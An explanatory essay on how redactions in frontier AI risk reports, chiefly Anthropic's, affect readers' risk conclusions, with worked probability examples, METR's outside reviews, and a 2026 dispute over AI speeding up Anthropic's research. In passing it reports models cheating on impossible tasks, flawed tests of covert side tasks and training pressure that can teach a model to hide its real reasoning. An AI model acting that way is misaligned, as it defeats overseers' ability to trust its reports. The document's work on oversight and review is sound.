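# Redacting frontier AI risk reports without changing the risk conclusions readers draw

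## What it means for a redaction to leave the risk conclusion unchanged

In a frontier AI risk report, a company that builds highly capable AI models estimates how much catastrophic risk those models pose and gives its reasons. Catastrophic risks are those of the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. The company's board, many of its staff and sometimes outside reviewers read the full version, but the company blacks out some passages in the version it releases to the public. Everyone else has to judge the risk from what remains. Whether they reach the same judgment as a reader of the full version depends on the contents of passages they cannot see.

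Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published a pilot risk report in 2025 and now commits to publishing a new one every three to six months. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specifies what the reports must contain. The company has to describe its threat models, which are the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe. It also has to give evidence, mostly from tests, of what its models can do and how they tend to behave, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It uses this material to judge the level of risk from each threat and then the overall level, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this overall judgment distinguishes a risk report from a system card, the older kind of document that developers publish alongside a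 new model. When they wrote in early 2026 for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, they knew of no other frontier company that explained in a structured way why it was going ahead.

The chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how such a case is structured. Anthropic builds it from eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it already knows about can be expected to do little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It supports the last claim on four grounds, including that the particular processes it used to train these models are unlikely to have produced such misalignment. The chapter then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment.

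A redaction weakens an argument like this when it removes information the argument depends on. The report can omit a customer's name without affecting the argument, but one of the supporting claims depends on details of the training process, which are also what a competitor would most like to read.

Developers redact for four main reasons, all of which Anthropic's policy lists: the passage could help someone cause harm, it contains trade secrets, the law or a contract forbids its release, or it would expose a private person. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave only the first two. All four reasons concern the consequences of publication, not how much the passage matters to the argument, so a passage can easily be both hazardous and decisive. For example, if a test shows that a model can talk a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the same detail makes the result convincing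 and dangerous to print.

### Redaction, omission and substitution

A redaction is the marked removal of a passage from the public version of a report. A black bar or bracketed note shows readers that something is missing and roughly where. An omission is relevant information that was left out of the report from the start, so no mark shows its absence. A substitute is a summary or an admission of fact that the developer gives in place of evidence it withholds.

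Omissions can matter even in a report with no visible redactions. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports, examined one chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found no specific redactions to comment on. But the chapter relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reader who counted redactions would have considered the chapter fully open. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says his judgment of the August report assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out anything worse.

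The August report also includes a redaction that Anthropic could have replaced with a substitute but didn't. Before publication, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, chat channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Anthropic published the model's review, which included the complaint that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned, when it could have printed an abstracted account. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, quotes the review as saying that the public record was "poorer for its absence". The suggestion is sensible, because there is usually an option between printing a whole passage and redacting all of it, though a critic may discount a model's opinion of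 its maker's report.

### When a redaction is harmless

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in certain cases, in which reviewers assess, among other things, whether the redactions "materially change the report's conclusions". That phrase needs a definition. A redaction is harmless for a given reader if the probability they assign to the risk after reading the public version is nearly the same as the one they would assign after reading the full version, and both fall on the same side of the threshold at which they would act, for instance by delaying a release or opening an inquiry.

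Neither condition implies the other. Estimates of 9.8% and 10.2% are nearly equal, but they fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. Estimates of 12% and 46% are both above it, but a reader who moved from one to the other would have learned a great deal.

Real reports rarely contain such numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it judged the risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". These phrases are coarse enough that a fair amount of evidence could be added or removed without changing the wording. Identical wording in the full and public versions is therefore weak evidence that a redaction did no harm.

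Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that a new model passes some danger threshold, and would act if the chance were 10% or more. The developer has run two tests, and it publishes the first and redacts the second. The strength of a test result is its likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability if the model were dangerous divided by its probability if the model were safe. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, and one below 1 is evidence against it. To update, the reader converts the starting probability to odds (10% is 1 to 9) and multiplies by the ratio.

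The published test is reassuring. Its ratio of 1/3 lowers the odds to 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6%, and a reader of the public version does not act. The redacted test has a ratio of 6. If the two tests are independent given the truth about the model, a reader of the full version also multiplies by 6, gets odds of 6 to 27, a probability of 18.2%, and acts. Both readers reasoned correctly from what they had, so the redaction alone explains why they decided differently.

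If the redacted result instead had a ratio of 1.1 and everything else stayed the same, the full reader would arrive at 3.9% and the public reader at 3.6%. The redaction would then be harmless, however much text it covered. The table gives the full reader's probability for a few possible values of the withheld ratio.

| Likelihood ratio of the withheld test | Full reader's probability | Side of the 10% threshold |
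|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9% | below |
| 2 | 6.9% | below |
| 4 | 12.9% | above |
| 6 | 18.2% | above |
| 10 | 27.0% | above |

The reader's decision flips at a ratio of 3, which exactly cancels the published test and returns the reader to 10%. A substitute can be vague, as long as the ratios it allows all fall on the same side of 3 as the true one. "A further test pointed towards danger" is too vague, because it fits any ratio above 1 and could leave the reader on either side. "A further test pointed towards danger, with a result between four and ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one" puts the reader between 12.9% and 27%. The reader then acts, as a reader of the full report would, without learning what the test was, how the developer ran it or what the model did. If the developer would say only "between two and ten times", the range would run from 6.9% to 27%, and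 the reader again could not tell whether to act.

This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. If the second test had reused most of the questions from the first, multiplying by the full ratio would count some of the same evidence twice. A good substitute therefore also indicates how much the withheld test overlaps with the published ones.

The mark left by a redaction can itself be evidence. If the developer redacts every test of a certain kind whatever the result, the reader learns nothing from the mark and should stay at 3.6%. If it redacts such tests only when the result is alarming, and the reader knows this, the reader can infer the result and should move to 18.2%. Readers seldom know the developer's practice that well, and an omission leaves them no mark to reason from.

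### Reaching a conclusion, being sure of it, and checking it

Two readers can hold the same probability with very different confidence. In the harmless case, where the withheld ratio was 1.1, the full reader has seen every result and puts the probability at 3.9%, while the public reader puts it at 3.6% and knows that a result is missing. If that result could plausibly have had any ratio from 1/6 to 6, seeing it might have moved the public reader's estimate to anywhere from 0.6% to 18.2%. The redaction is harmless by the definition above, but the public reader has good reason to be less confident in the estimate, and perhaps to ask for more tests or a wider margin of safety.

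Developers' confidence in their conclusions also varies. In the August report, Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" about an unreleased system called Model 2, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic had redacted that sentence, readers could have drawn the same conclusion without knowing that Anthropic was less sure of it.

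Readers can reach the right conclusion from a redacted report without being able to check it. In the worked example, a reader of the substitute reaches the right side of the threshold only by taking the developer's word that the ratio lies between four and ten. If the developer misread its own test and the true ratio is 2, a reader of the full version might notice, but a reader of the substitute could not. Williams and Freund raise this worry about the whole format, because Anthropic judges its own progress and also decides what to redact. The gap between what readers are told and what they can check is unusually wide in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, so the public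 can adopt those conclusions but do little to test them.

Readers with access to the full material sometimes reach a different view. METR read a private version of the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low at the time, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a report supports several risk conclusions, so a redaction may leave readers' conclusion about the size of the risk unchanged and still affect their conclusion about whether a threshold has been passed.

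### Two ways to make up for what is missing

One remedy is to give readers a substitute they can reason from, like the sentence about the withheld test. American criminal courts do this when they let prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary that leaves the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. The other is to use an intermediary, a person or body allowed to see the full material and act or report on behalf of those who aren't.

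METR has been this kind of intermediary for several developers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text that included the five passages missing from the public version, so METR could compare the two directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which dealt with AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in a single sentence that, except where noted, the four companies redacted nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. An intermediary can sometimes also describe what was removed. Lucas Sato, who co-wrote METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed the redactions as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them had affected the conclusions or the tone. A list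 like that at least lets an outsider see why the claim is believable.

An intermediary's assurance that redacted material left its conclusion unchanged applies only to readers who started with roughly the same estimate of the risk. Suppose the intermediary started at 1% and the reader at 10%. The published test lowers the intermediary's estimate to 0.3%, and the redacted test, with its ratio of 6, raises it to 2%. The intermediary can honestly report that the redacted material left its conclusion below the 10% threshold, but the same material raises the reader's estimate from 3.6% to 18.2%. The direction and strength of the evidence are useful to readers whatever their starting estimate. A summary substituted for the redacted text has the opposite weakness, because the developer usually writes it, but an intermediary who has seen the original can confirm that it is fair.

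## Anthropic's redaction rules and the first outside reviews

Readers can interpret an intermediary's assurance more easily when they know what the intermediary had to look for. Anthropic sets this out in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has one section on what the company may redact from a risk report and another on when outsiders must review the result. METR had already used the same questions about redaction to review two earlier Anthropic reports, so there is some evidence of what reviewers find when they use them.

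### What the company may black out

Anthropic gives four broadly worded reasons for redaction. The legal reason includes export controls and national security restrictions, and the commercial reason includes "other confidential business information". The reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so Anthropic could redact for others, though it aims to redact as little as possible.

Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. It added this requirement in July 2026, noting that its previous report had already met it. However, it only aims to give a brief reason for redactions, and it expects that reason will often be "very high-level". A footnote reading "intellectual property protection" is therefore enough, though readers learn very little from it about how much is missing.

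Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic now has to give it to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company said it made the change because some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic still counts on the 200 as a check, since they can compare the full report with the public one and object if too much is missing. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the official who runs it, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They might also notice an omission that no outside reader would. But the policy assigns none of them to compare the two versions, and they all work for the company. Each would also have to imagine reading the public text without knowing what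 was redacted, which is hard.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic calls outside review an experiment and says it is working to make it a regular practice. It commits to a full review only when both the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

A report is significantly redacted if the missing passages contain information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This definition is demanding because it depends on whether readers can assess the conclusion for themselves. A report that replaced a hidden test result with an accurate range, as in the worked example, could still count as significantly redacted. The definition is more lenient about omissions, which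 it does not cover.

Four parties can decide that a report meets the definition: the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of the board's members). Anthropic's wording seems to let any one of them decide alone. Other employees can raise concerns, but neither they nor anyone outside the company can make the decision.

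A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress, for reasons that plausibly include automation, is running at double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen under those conditions. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were speeding up research a great deal but other factors kept the overall pace constant or slowed it.

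A review is required only when both conditions hold, so Anthropic could redact most of a report on a model just short of the threshold without triggering one. The threshold also covers only AI research. Being able to help people make biological weapons does not qualify a model as highly capable, even though a chapter on such weapons would probably have the most redactions for public safety.

The Trust can make up for some of this. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and wrote that in its place he would at least request one next time.

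For a full review, Anthropic must share the report with outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to preserve a legal right, so it can't withhold something just because it might leak. It can divide the report among several reviewers as long as each section goes to at least one of them. Dividing it could weaken the check on redactions, because a redacted detail about training in one chapter may support a claim in a chapter that the same reviewer never reads.

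### The four questions about redactions

Besides judging the risk argument, the reviewer answers four questions about what the company blacked out:

- **Scope:** what is the general nature and extent of the redactions?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
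- **Materiality:** are any of the redactions material to any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report's claims?

Williams and Freund paraphrased the materiality question as whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower because it depends on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. If a reviewer agrees with every claim in the report, then no redaction, whatever it hides, can be material.

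Suppose a reviewer and a public reader both start at a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the redacted passage describes a reassuring test with a likelihood ratio of 1/6. The reviewer's odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 54, a probability of 1.8%, and the reviewer agrees with the developer that the risk is low. The public reader stays at 10%, which is high enough to act on. If the materiality question is whether any redaction bears on a disagreement with the developer, the reviewer can truthfully answer no, even though the reviewer agrees only because of the redacted test. A reviewer could also answer yes because of a redaction that bears on a minor disagreement but would not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

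In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of an Anthropic risk report, describes the redactions as fairly small and says Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered how the company filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research.

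METR agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on redacted information to agree that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. A review limited to disagreements could have left this out, but METR identified two redactions as material to its assessment of the report's claims. They were an estimate of the increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) behind Opus 4, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

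On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also added a statement to the public version that it had shared this estimate and these details. Readers could then see which part of the argument depended on hidden evidence, and they could learn from METR's review that an outsider had found that evidence persuasive. They still did not have the figures, which METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold because they would plausibly help its competitors. METR had not been able to verify the compute estimates directly, so readers were relying partly on METR's trust in Anthropic.

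### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic did not have to submit its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, for review either. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had judged that this model did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. It published the report anyway because ruling the threshold out had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The position is less clear for newer models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish news item, cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic has activated part of the policy.

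METR reviewed the text that Anthropic sent it on 11 February 2026 and then a revised text of 3 March. It recommends reading its review of the February text. METR's findings about redaction are the same in both reviews. Anthropic made five redactions, each with a footnote, and attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons".

METR thought the intellectual property labels were broadly appropriate, but pointed out that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the remaining passage "public safety and operational security reasons". These small corrections matter somewhat because the label is often all a public reader knows about a redacted passage. "Operational security" suggests that the passage concerns how Anthropic protects itself, which a reader would not guess from "public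 safety".

METR judged that releasing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought the company could release some information from one passage, which it did not identify, with little downside. Overall, the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on METR's conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public readers also had that evidence, so the five redactions put them at little disadvantage compared with METR.

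### What METR learned outside the report

METR also had information that was in neither version of the report. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its assessment. The table lists six cases from METR's two reviews.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| More about whether its training tasks reward power-seeking | A significant issue became a minor one |
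| Why the model refuses to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did | METR dropped an issue |
| That the model generally reasons about its cheating on a set of impossible tasks | METR dropped an issue |
| That the model scored low on a test whose result the report had not given | METR dropped an issue |
| How much scale and training changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | METR took less reassurance from the older model's behaviour |
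| That a test of covert side tasks had flaws, and the model's true score was probably lower than the published one | METR worried slightly less about that result and slightly more about the report's other experiments |

Some of the answers METR received privately weakened the report's argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. For the flawed test, readers of the report saw a worrying score but not the reason METR had to think it was too high. Knowing that reason would also have made them trust the other experiments less.

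Some of this information reached the public. Anthropic revised the report after METR's first review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR also deleted its note about the missing test result, because Anthropic had added information about it to the March text. METR's review outlined most of the rest. But Anthropic could veto the review or remove sensitive details from it. It still had that right when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. After Anthropic checked the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one point to reveal less about the changes in scale and training.

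METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave each of these pieces of information out of the report. It checked each of the five marked passages for justification, balance and materiality, but not the private answers. The private answers changed its rating of several issues, while the marked passages had little effect on its conclusions.

The private answers also affected how METR graded the report. METR rated whether the report gave adequate information for each major claim, and one significant issue was enough to lower the rating. It initially had a significant issue with the information about power-seeking in training. After receiving the answers, it reduced this to a minor issue and rated the information behind that claim "sufficient". But the answers were not in the report, so public readers still lacked the information that METR had found missing.

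If Anthropic had put its answers in the full report and then redacted them, it would have had to mark each redaction, and METR would have judged whether it was fair. There is no sign that Anthropic left the answers out to avoid this, and most of them look like ordinary follow-up detail. But under these rules, a brief report with a long private correspondence behind it will seem more open than a thorough report with many redactions. Anthropic has a separate duty to include any consideration material to its risk analysis. A reviewer is well placed to check whether Anthropic met this duty, but would have to list what it learned privately and ask whether each item belonged in the report.

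The pilot review had also depended on private answers. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm but could not publish the responses. In one response, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written-out reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real reasons out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to compare the responses with what individual employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

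### A chapter with nothing blacked out

METR's third review, in May 2026, covered the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The chapter had no redactions, but METR did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

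METR eventually agreed with the chapter's conclusion because of evidence from outside the chapter. It had tested the model itself, and in the months since the model's release nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The chapter itself gave readers too little reason to believe the conclusion, even though it had no visible redactions.

Some of the weaknesses were in reasoning that any careful reader could have examined. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic also relied on the claim that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that,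 for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had chosen it, each might have meant 1% or 45%, and a reader whose threshold for action is 10% would not know whether their estimates were above or below it. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, which METR thought might have nudged them towards lower answers. METR got the questionnaire privately, so the public learned about these problems from METR's review.

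Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first given more worrying answers. Three had thought the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two had thought it already did. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and explained that, after it followed up, these employees turned out to have had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR noted that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

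In correspondence for the May review, Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly answered "no" to the question. The company had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

One missing answer out of 16 does not change the risk much, but it shows that an error in unredacted text can get past an outside reviewer. In its March review of the sabotage report, which used the same survey, METR criticised the follow-up but still wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR had by then read the full report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

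## The 2026 dispute over how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

In August 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, and it gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. It wrote in the public version of its risk report that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In the private version, it put its best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. No other known difference between what Anthropic has told the public and what it has told reviewers came as close to changing the conclusion.

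### Why a factor of two matters

The figure comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross if the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. A doubling would matter because it could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would also be a bigger change inside the company than it sounds, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted text. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing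 power for experiments, so extra labour helps only up to a point. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Allowing for that, she guesses that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive, though she thinks the true figure could be well above or below that.

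The speed-up also affects whether outsiders must review a risk report, because doubling the pace of research is one of the two ways a model can count as highly capable. Anthropic estimates the speed-up itself, from the kind of data it redacts. If its estimate is 1.97 and the model has not qualified the other way, no review is compulsory however heavily the company redacts the report, whereas an estimate of 2 would make review compulsory if the report were heavily redacted.

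### Two versions of the August report

The public version runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

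Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research, which was a fair reading of the public text. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the key words as "but not yet by a factor of 2".

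In the private version, which Brinsa also quotes, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two instead of less than two.

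The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it fits a speed-up of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97, and the chance that the real figure is over the threshold is very different in the two cases. Suppose a reader thinks the true speed-up is equally likely to be above or below their central estimate, and 90% likely to be within a factor of 1.5 of it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the chance they give to a true doubling depends on their central estimate as follows.

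| Reader's central estimate of the speed-up | Chance that the true figure is 2 or more |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 12% |
| 1.7 | 25% |
| 1.9 | 42% |
| 1.97 | 48% |

A reader of the public version, told that research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, might reasonably estimate a speedup of 1.5 times and a 12% chance. A reader of the private version starts near 1.97, lowers the figure a little because Anthropic thought it too high, and ends up at around 40%. If the public version had said "roughly two", and readers had taken that to mean 1.8 to 2.2, they would have put the chance between about one third and two thirds. Those two words would probably not have helped a competitor.

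Whether the two readers reach different conclusions depends on what they are deciding. Both put the chance of a doubling below one half, so both would say that the models had probably not crossed the threshold. But an early warning is meant to let people act before they are sure. Someone who would want an outside review at a 25% chance would ask for one after reading the private version but not after reading the public one. METR read the private version and thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but it had also seen much other non-public data by then, so its view does not show how much the missing sentences alone would have changed a reader's conclusion.

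By November Brinsa could print the private wording. Perhaps it had never been very sensitive, in which case Anthropic could have published it in August. Or perhaps it was no longer sensitive because Anthropic had newer models by then.

### What METR saw and what it estimated

METR published its review of the August chapter on 5 November 2026, together with a longer assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. It did not request or get hands-on access to Anthropic's unreleased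 models, as Brinsa notes, but it saw their benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees could first use them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

Some of this became public and improved the evidence available to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9.

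Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main published measurement behind this conclusion is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares METR's overall judgment, which also drew on the redacted evidence, with the result it got from the index.

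| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Changing that assumption alone could put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers are included: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

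METR and the policy also measure doubling against different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the rate over a fixed period, whereas the policy, as Cotra summarises it, uses the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. METR said its estimate could be too high if, for example, the historical rate was unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above the one METR used, a speed-up of 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's measure, well short of the threshold.

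Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly met the threshold by July. The three positions are similar, but the policy's consequences depend on Anthropic's.

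### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

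Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher credited AI with letting people test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the experiment took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her rough figure. METR gave the polls very little weight. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

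An outsider, Tadepalli (2026), puts AI's share much lower, at less than half, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, because faster researchers are of little use if they cannot test their ideas. He illustrates this with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress is twice as fast. Crediting that whole doubling to faster researchers would overlook the added computing power.

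Tadepalli's concern is about the computing power researchers use for experiments, so METR's finding on training compute does not resolve it. A defender of the 80% figure could reply that the extra experiments are also due to AI, if Anthropic bought the computing power only because its researchers had become fast enough to use it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "due to AI" means and partly about how much Anthropic expanded its experimental computing power, and when.

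METR may have seen data that would establish those facts. But as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. Tadepalli therefore has to argue from a general formula and cannot tell whether METR already accounted for his objection. His argument is relevant to the policy's requirement that automation plausibly be one of the reasons for the acceleration. The word "plausibly" makes that requirement easier to meet, however, and a share somewhat under half might still be enough.

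### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. METR quoted the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did not endorse this explanation, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

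The reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. A technique that makes one company's models improve faster would do the same for its competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want it to spread. But this reason could justify withholding almost anything informative about the speed of research, because evidence that explains more clearly why Anthropic is accelerating is also likely to be more useful to other developers.

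To show readers what they were missing, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR wrote that it described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant place in the text. But some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to hide.

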